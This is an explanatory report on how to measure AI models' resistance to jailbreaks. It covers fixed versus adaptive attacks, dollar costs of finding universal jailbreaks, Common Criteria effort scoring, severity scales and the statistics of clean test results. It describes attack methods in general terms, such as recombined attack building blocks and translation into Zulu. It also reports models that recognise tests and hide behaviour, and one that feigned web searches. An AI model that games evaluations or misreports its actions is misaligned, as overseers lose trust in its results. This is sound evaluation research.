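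Fixed attacks are useful for comparing models because every model faces the same ones. Timm and colleagues ran one set against Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Ten attacks chosen by an expert had worked reliably on biological requests with Grok 4.3, but none worked reliably with Grok 4.5. In the other four domains they tested, the number of attacks that worked was about the same or higher for Grok 4.5. This would have been much harder to show clearly with a new team of adaptive attackers for each model, because any difference might have come from the teams.

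Testing with old attacks can also reveal neglected safeguards. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain, which makes an elaborate adaptive test of the model unnecessary.

Developers can prepare for fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreak methods for their own test because they expect word-for-word copies to work less well, as developers patch the exact versions that circulate. A model that resists a published list of attacks may have safeguards that hold, or it may only be patched against that list. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, complains that organisations test against different sets of attacks without specifying what is in them, which makes their claims hard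 to reproduce or to defend to an auditor. In version 0.5 of its own jailbreak benchmark, 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under attack than without it. This is good evidence that known attacks weaken most models, but almost no evidence of how models hold up against an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack.

Adaptive attacks come closer to what a determined person would do. According to Timm and colleagues, they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Two models that look equally strong against fixed attacks may therefore differ a lot against adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks are also resource-intensive because each needs its own search against the live model, so FAR.AI left them out. Comparing models this way is harder too, because a team that attacks one model in March and another in April has had a month's practice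 by the second test. An evaluator should therefore use several teams and vary the order in which they test the models.

Skill and adaptation are separate, though easily confused. In FAR.AI's test, a program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 building blocks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same blocks. The red-teamer did not tune the attacks to any particular model, so both sets were fixed, but the red-teamer's attacks were far more successful. A report that describes its attacks only as "fixed" or "static" therefore omits who chose them, which can affect the results.

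### Why effort often tells more than a success rate

An attack success rate depends on which attempts the tester counts. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (6.3%) worked reliably, compared with 385 of the red-teamer's 500 (77%). Neither figure is the model's true rate, because a rate is defined only for a specified attacker.

The effort needed to defeat the safeguards is easier to compare with the actor in a test plan than a success rate is. If an attack takes 200 hours of skilled work, the fraudster with 40 hours will probably fail, but the gang may not. A tester can't tell from a 2% success rate whether either would succeed. If an attacker can send a new request every ten seconds, and each has an independent 2% chance of working, the attack will take about eight minutes on average. A developer could present a reduction to 1% as a large improvement, but it would add only about eight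 minutes to the attack.

Success rates are more useful when the attacker can't retry. If a criminal sends one e-mail with a hidden instruction to each of a million inboxes, the success rate determines the number of victims, and how long the e-mail took to write hardly matters. Success rates are also useful for comparing versions of a model, as long as the attacks stay the same.

The time one team takes to find its first jailbreak is an unreliable measure of the effort required, because it varies widely by chance. Suppose a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find on average and is equally likely to turn up in any hour. About 22% of teams would find one within 10 hours, and about 8% would still be looking after 100. An evaluator who has hired one team can't tell whether it was lucky, so it is better to hire several and publish all their times. When a program makes the attempts, hours alone are a poor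 measure of effort, so the report should also give the number of requests and the money spent.

Finding a jailbreak also takes more effort than using one. If someone spends the 200 hours and the method then appears on a forum, the next person needs only a few minutes. Measuring how long a jailbreak takes to find is therefore a poor way to estimate the effort that next person needs. The insurer's fraudster, who looks for published jailbreaks, is in this position.

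### How the Common Criteria score effort

The Common Criteria for security products assign a numerical score to the effort an attack requires. They also separate functional testing from abuse testing, with one class of requirements covering whether the security functions work as specified and another, called vulnerability assessment, covering whether an attacker can defeat them.

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) explains the scoring in a guide for evaluators and developers. Evaluators assign points for each of five things an attack requires, and the total is its attack potential. In one of the guide's two worked examples, an expert modifies an attack tool from the Internet and succeeds within two weeks. In the other, an experienced person downloads a tool that already works and succeeds within a day.

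| What the attack requires | Points | Modified tool | Ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7 | 4 | 0 |
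| Attack potential | | 12 | 3 |

The buyer's needs determine how much the product must withstand. The standard has seven assurance levels. At levels 1 to 3, the product must resist attacks worth up to 9 points, so an attack that needs 12 is harder than anything it has to stop, and it passes. At level 4 it must also resist attacks worth 10 to 13 points, so it fails. The attack that needs only 3 points fails it at every level. (These values come from version 3.1 of the standard. A 2022 edition has replaced it, so evaluators should check the current tables before scoring a product.)

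A product can pass even if the evaluators have broken into it. This follows from the idea that nobody needs protection against every conceivable attacker, and it requires evaluators to state which attackers they mean. IPA points out that the two examples differ in whether a directly usable tool is on the Internet. If somebody publishes one, a product that passed at level 3 will fail at that level, even if its code has not changed. IPA therefore wants evaluators to search for public tools and recalculate with up-to-date information, even if they have scored a similar product before.

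The method also differs from McDermott and Fox's, in which a team imitates attackers, because the evaluators use information an attacker may not have. They read the design documents, and at level 4 the source code, to find where the product might be weak. Then they try the attack and work out what an outsider would have needed to discover the flaw, devise the attack and carry it out. A good evaluator can find in a day a flaw that would take an outsider a month, and score it as a month. That estimate may be wrong, but the result depends less on whether one team happened to do well. The method applies only partly to AI. Evaluators can inspect an account check or a filter's rules, but no design document shows which requests a model's training has failed to cover.

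They also have to score every route of attack. In IPA's example, a layman might guess a password by trying for a long time, while a more skilled person might crack it quickly with many computers, and the product has to withstand both.

A public chatbot's result on this scale depends heavily on access. Anyone can open an account, which may give 0 points, and an ordinary laptop gives another 0. An expert who needed up to a month and only public information would score 4 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 10. The chatbot would then pass at level 3 and fail at level 4. The points for access reflect how hard it is to reach the product without being noticed before the attack succeeds. If the developer monitors for attacks and closes accounts effectively enough for access to count as difficult, the same attack scores 20 and the chatbot also passes at level 4. It still fails at that level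 if the attacker can open another account under a false name. Many jailbreak tests leave out monitoring, which on this scale could add more points than the difference between a layman and an expert.

Adding the points can give different attackers the same score. A score of 12 may describe the expert with two weeks and a modified tool, or a layman with a month, specialised equipment and moderate access. A buyer who fears one of them more than the other needs to see the five separate numbers. The score also leaves out how much damage the attack does. Evaluators count only attacks on the security functions that the product's own documentation names as the target of the evaluation, so an attack that makes the product unavailable may not count.

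### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI expressed an attacker's effort in dollars by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They define this as an attack that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. The domains are hacking and four types of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive. The full set has 360 requests. In the domains where the labels were most open to dispute, the researchers first checked that the models almost always refused the requests without a jailbreak. This guards against harmless questions mislabelled as harmful, like those Chouldechova and colleagues found.

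| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the price of testing one attack multiplied by the number of attacks an attacker should expect to test. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so the $58 cost works out to a little under $4 per attack. The full calculation also corrects for attacks that largely duplicate each other. For the two models whose safeguards held, the figure is a statistical lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher. All four developers have since released newer models.

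The difference between $58 and $14,000 is too large to dismiss as an artifact of the method, and Timm and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same under other cost estimates. The difference also matters to people who use none of these models, because an attacker refused by one model can try the next. An attacker who needs only one model therefore has to pay only the lowest price on the market, not the average. This holds only if the cheapest model is good enough for the job, which FAR.AI's test was not designed to establish.

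The exact dollar figures deserve less trust. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and combines the building blocks of attacks at random. The toolkit took a team of researchers to build, though FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), notes that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, so a person with that experience would usually need only one or two tries and would spend almost nothing on testing. The announcement also says the $58 attack worked across every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one domain, and the random attacks tended to work in just one.

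Scoring errors also affect the count of universal jailbreaks. A reply counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. On 600 replies that people had labelled, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The false alarms are nearly harmless, because a few of them can't lift a useless attack above the 75% bar. The misses matter more, because if the graders missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded above 75%. The misses were probably not spread so evenly across attacks, but the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

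A success in this test also doesn't mean the attacker got correct instructions. The people who labelled the replies were experienced red-teamers but not chemists or biologists. They judged whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer could pass. The test therefore measures what it takes to get past the safeguards, while the uplift trials measure whether the help is useful.

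### Rates from public competitions

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In its November 2026 results, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, as did 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. Many of the attacks come from public competitions, in which Gray Swan hides the models' names and pays for successful attacks, and it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the competition from 16 to 27 November, the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

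A large group of paid outsiders who can adapt to a model's replies is a more demanding test than a published list of attacks. But when Gray Swan tries a successful competition attack on another model, that attack may now be a fixed one, because nobody has adapted it to the new target.

An average over attempts also hides differences between the people who made them. In Gray Swan's competition totals, one group of 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate is therefore too high for most of the group, and the safeguards must have been much weaker against the best attackers than it suggests. The insurer would want to know the success rate for people like its fraudster and how long they took.

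Measuring a low attack success rate also requires an accurate scorer. FAR.AI's graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so a model that resisted every attack would still score about 2.3%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical weapons. The graders were accurate enough for FAR.AI's 75% bar, but they couldn't have measured a rate of 1.4%. MLCommons reports a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for the scorer in its benchmark. If that is the share of harmless replies the scorer marks as violations, a model with perfect safeguards would appear to fail almost a third of the time. Anyone who publishes a rate of 1% or 2% should say how they checked the apparent successes. Having people read them is preferable.

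### How serious a successful jailbreak is

The cost of finding a jailbreak and its success rate don't measure its severity. Both can be the same for a jailbreak that produces a rude poem and one that produces a working attack on a power station. Developers and outside testers often disagree about severity. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

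In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It scores four factors: capability gain (how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do), breadth (how many kinds of task it works on), how easily someone who knows the method can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the method. Anthropic adds the scores to give a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The company may raise the result if the sum seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

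A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that when the flaw became public in December 2021, no other tool could find it, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated level 0, since every scanner detects the flaw.

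A new public tool can make a product fail under the Common Criteria, because it makes the attack easier, but it can make a jailbreak trivial on Anthropic's scale, because the attacker then gains less from the jailbreak. Both results are reasonable, since the Common Criteria concern how hard a safeguard is to defeat and Anthropic's scale concerns what the attacker gains by defeating it. A tester who reports only one of these could omit that a very easy jailbreak is worthless, or that a very dangerous one took a year to find.

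In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed an industry-wide scheme for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scheme uses capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the system software companies use to rate the severity of security flaws. These criteria are close to three of the four parts of Anthropic's draft. If developers and outside testers adopt the same scale, they can at least argue about a particular score instead of about what "severe" means. They may still disagree about capability gain, which is the hardest part to measure and the one developers have most reason to be optimistic about.

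Severity schemes also apply only to jailbreaks that somebody has already found. A developer could rate every reported jailbreak as minor and fix each within a day, and still have no estimate of how much effort the next attacker would need to find a serious one.

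## What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests and every reply is harmless. This is a clean result, meaning a test run in which the testers saw no harmful output. It is more useful to start by calculating how often a flawed model would pass the same test than to use the standard error, which would give a margin of zero.

### The rule of three

If each request has a probability p of producing a harmful reply, and the requests are independent, the model gets through n of them cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a model would pass only 5% of the time:

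(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 520 requests it gives 0.58%. The exact solution is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A developer who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The 0.57% figure is an upper limit on the model's rate of harm, not an estimate of it. A model with a higher rate would have passed less than 5% of the time, so the developer can reasonably rule out higher rates, but lower ones remain possible. A model that does harm once in 1,000 requests would pass with probability 0.999^520, or 59%.

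Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only rates above about 3%. Drug-safety staff apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

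That distortion matters when someone uses the limit to make a decision. Suppose a developer tests one type of harm with 100 requests and another with 10,000, and both results are clean. The limits are 3% and 0.03%. If the developer spends its safety budget where the limit is highest, it will prioritise preventing the first type of harm only because it tested that type less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should state their prior beliefs about the rate and combine them openly with the test result.

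### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and does harm at some rate, or it is acceptable and does harm half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by its probability from the acceptable one. With 520 requests and rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it is:

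[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77

The unsafe model passes 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. A reader who began with even odds that the model is unsafe would multiply those odds by this ratio, which lowers the probability from 50% to 43%.

Turning the formula round gives the number of independent requests, all with harmless replies, that a test needs:

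| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

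Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, meets the first three standards for a harm rate of one in 100 but none of them for one in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, because evaluators can learn a good deal about common harms from them.

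A clean result is much weaker evidence about rare harms. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent requests. Even that many harmless replies would not halve the odds if the unsafe rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur wants the field to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut the odds to a hundredth. The number of requests needed also depends on what counts as acceptable. If an unsafe model does harm on one request in 1,000, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 4,602 clean requests when an acceptable model does harm half as often, and about 2,560 when it does harm a tenth as often.

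### When one harmful reply outweighs a clean run

Now suppose that one of the 520 replies is harmful. If an unsafe model produces harmful replies at a rate of one in 1,000 and a safe model at one in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is about 1.54, so the odds that the model is unsafe rise by about half. Kaur measures such changes in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The single harmful reply raises the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.625 bits, while a clean result lowers them by 0.375 bits.

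In a test of 520 requests, a clean result and one harmful reply are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is 1.33 in 1,000. At lower rates the harmful reply is stronger evidence, and at one in 10,000 it is about 26 times as strong. At higher rates the clean result is stronger. The rate at which they are equal falls as the test grows, and for 100,000 requests it is about seven in a million.

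In Kaur's example above the crossing point, where the unsafe rate is one in 100, a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful reply, but both favour the acceptable model. An unsafe model would be expected to give about five harmful replies in 520 and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful reply is fewer than expected from either. One harmful reply stops counting against the model once the unsafe rate reaches 2.67 in 1,000. The unsafe rate must therefore fall in the narrow range between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000 for a clean result to outweigh a harmful reply that points the other way.

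One working recipe for a nerve agent should not reassure a tester who expected five. The calculation concerns how often the model does harm, but the recipe also shows that the model can do it at all. If a testing procedure produces false findings of this kind 1% of the time, a finding that the tester can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because a model that rarely uses the ability would probably pass too. The tester should report the rate and the recipe separately.

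### Prompts that resemble each other

All these numbers assume independent requests, but test designers often write one template and vary it. If a model refuses one request for a fake prescription, it will probably refuse the next 24 versions. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between families rather than within them. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts as a separate observation, and if ρ is 1, each family counts as one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the correction as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

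Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a ρ of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the prompts carry as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model in which the harm rate varies between families.

Clustering weakens a clean result more than it weakens an ordinary score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, which would be about 1.8 here. The upper limit from a clean result grows by roughly the full design effect of 3.4, because it depends on 1/n rather than 1/√n.

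Measured design effects can be far larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each rule. Its average ρ is 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. The benchmark therefore carries as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. The margin on a score of 75% widens from 1.2 points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put each of 120 prompts to models 20 times, and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

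Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because the results do not vary when every reply is harmless. They have to estimate it from a weaker model that fails some of the same prompts, or assume a cautious value.

A report can also change what it counts partway through. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 disclosure for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to at least one reply worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had taken five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one reply was bad in each of the four cases, the rate per reply is 0.24%, and if all five were, it is 1.2%. The rate per reply is the one that matters, because users receive replies, but readers can't calculate it from what Anthropic published.

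### One attack campaign is one trial

If a red-teamer sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the last reply, the messages are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh run of an automated attacker, with nothing carried over from the first.

If the red-teamer fails and reports 100 harmless replies, the sample size is one, because all the replies come from a single campaign. An attacker of the same skill could still have up to a 95% chance of success on the next campaign. Five independent failed campaigns lower that limit to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%. Applying the rule of three to the 100 replies would wrongly put the harm rate below 3%.

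A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the attack usually works on unsafe models and seldom on safe ones. If the attack succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one, each failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Failed campaigns | Evidence | Odds that the model is unsafe |
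|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | Divided by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | Divided by 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 | No change |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 3.32 bits | Divided by 10 |

The first three rows use Kaur's figures, which are illustrative, not measured. One failure by the attack in the top row is slightly stronger evidence of safety than five failures by the attack in the second, although both attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models. At an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless replies to provide as much evidence as that single failure. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety, so a high attack success rate is a poor reason to trust a red team's clean result.

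By the formula, the value of a campaign depends on the ratio of the two chances of failure, whereas Kaur attributes it to the gap between the two success rates. The gap is only nine points in the bottom row and 80 in the top row, but a failure in the bottom row is stronger evidence because that attack almost never fails against unsafe models. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 97% instead of 99%, the failure divides the odds by about 3 instead of 10.

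### Positive controls

An ineffective red team will also report a clean result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers of any report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied. A positive control, which is a model known to have the fault, helps answer the first question. The testers attack it with the same method and budget, and how often they find the fault gives them an estimate of q₁. Without that estimate, they can't judge how strongly a failure to find the fault in the real target suggests that it is absent.

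*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used planted flaws as a control. The researchers put the flaws in models that predict patient outcomes, for example by reversing the effect of age on the risk of death. They fixed their judging rules before training the models and kept the list of flaws sealed. A language model looked for the flaws using only queries. It found most of them in all three runs but missed one every time, a reversal in how a visuospatial disorder affected the predicted risk of death. A script written for the audit found that flaw, so it was detectable. A clean report from this auditor would be good evidence against a reversed age effect but very poor evidence against the flaw it missed.

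AI developers do build deliberately misaligned models to test their controls. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic trains such models to check that its monitoring catches them. Kaur complains that developers almost never publish how often their tests get past the controls.

Testers also need enough control runs to estimate the rate precisely. If a team breaks the control in nine of ten campaigns, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With a q₀ of 10%, failing to break the real target could then divide the odds by anything from 2 to 360.

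The choice of control also matters. Any team can get harmful replies from a helpful-only model, so success against one doesn't show that the team can get past safeguards. A better control for a jailbreak test would be a model with full safeguards and one known weakness that the testers haven't heard about. Even this control may differ from the target. If the target recognises the test and behaves well because of it, while the control doesn't, q₁ will be too high and the clean result will look stronger than it is.

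### Where the calculation is weakest

Kaur assumes the harm rates in these calculations. Published estimates for leading models are scarce, and Kaur defends the general conclusions more firmly than the exact percentages. Developers can measure some rates directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

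In that work, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, which also suggests that 100,000 is a low limit for a large developer. But even a sample of one million has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

Independence can fail in a way that no design effect captures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises the whole test and hides its behaviour throughout. Such a model has at least a 10% chance of passing, however long the test is, so a clean result can never cut the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten. After a few thousand requests, the tester would do better to make the test more realistic than to add more requests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared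 with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The upper limit on the rate of harmful replies also depends on how many the scorer misses. FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of real successes. If a scorer misses that share of harmful replies at random, 520 apparently harmless replies put the upper limit at about 0.75% instead of 0.57%. If it misses every harmful reply of one type, the test sets no limit on that type.

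Estimating success against safe models is even harder, because it isn't clear that any exist. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI had evaluated 22 models with 1.8 million attempts and found every one vulnerable to jailbreaks. If "safe" means that nobody can ever break the model, testers have no model they can use to measure q₀. They can instead define it by attacker effort, for example by calling a model safe if people like the insurer's fraudster rarely break it in 40 hours. When q₀ is uncertain, Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which gives the lowest estimate of how strong the evidence is. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is at most 50%, one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at least five.

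A clean result also depends on the choice of prompts. If all 520 requests are in English and the safeguards fail in Zulu, the result will be clean, but the test won't have measured what a Zulu speaker could obtain. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary traffic, though they were never meant to. Whether they resemble real attacks is unknown, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

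Hard prompts are also poor predictors of how a model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, results on that set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time. The simulated conversations predicted it 92% of the time for the same types of misbehaviour. The general reason, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), is that a search for failures shows where a model fails but not how likely users are to end up there.

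### Estimating rare harm from fewer samples

Kaur says that the limits would change if somebody found a method where the amount of testing needed grew more slowly as harm became rarer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe such a method for part of the problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests much more often, and sample replies from the altered version. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If half the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a rate of that size from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original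 model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have. Its estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a type of harm that the original does produce, a weakness that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. A low estimate may then mean only that the altered model didn't produce the dangerous replies.

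Importance sampling also estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change that risk. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of replying harmfully. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, the chance was 28%. Importance sampling therefore weakens Kaur's argument about how many replies a tester needs, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the prompts.

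### Comparing attack success rates across models

Clean results are of little help in deciding which of two models is safer. If one model gives no harmful replies to 520 requests and another gives two, the difference may be luck, because when two equally safe models give two harmful replies between them, both come from the second model a quarter of the time. By Kaur's calculation, a test with 520 prompts per model has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that one model does harm 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The same 520 prompts are enough to rule out a 1% rate for either model, so a test can set an upper limit on each model's rate without showing which model is safer.

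More prompts do not help if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. In their example, one jailbreak gets 392 tries and another gets only one, and comparing them is the same mistake as comparing survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to measure its quantity accurately.

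Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee validity. In one of their examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It simply makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
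| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks considerably worse, though the models are equally safe. An earlier study found this kind of bias in practice. Its judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A tester who has measured both kinds of error for each model can correct the rates. The tester subtracts the judge's false alarm rate from the measured success rate, then divides by the judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. This gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) for Model A and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) for Model B, both of which are 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's performance separately for each model and each type of jailbreak, define success precisely, and check that a reply to each prompt really would be harmful.

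The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes. The figure was 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the replies were. The researchers read 50 of one model's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The number of tries also mattered. On the same model, one attack led another by 32 points when it ran five separate searches. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers cut those searches to one and allowed both attacks the same number of candidate replies.

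Nguyen and colleagues point out that when two judges disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) checked several common judges against human decisions and found that these differing definitions seriously hinder comparisons between studies.

Many developers don't publish enough for readers to attempt any of these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one measurement of harm that included exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on each other.

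## How single scores merge the questions

Even an accurate rate misleads a reader who takes it as the answer to a different question. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, written for FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. The 0.3% comes from an abuse test in which the attacker asks once and gives up. It is useful to a company that wants to know how the model will respond to a curious customer, but almost no use to the travel insurer, whose fraudster has 40 hours to work on an attack.

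### Refusal mistaken for resistance

Readers can't tell from a benchmark's name which of these two figures they are looking at. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. In the original version, testers applied 16 attack methods to the requests, but HELM Safety, a Stanford test suite, sends them unaltered. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page by a Stanford group that studies AI measurement, points out this difference. Two HarmBench scores for one model could therefore differ as much as Kimi's two figures, and both could be correct.

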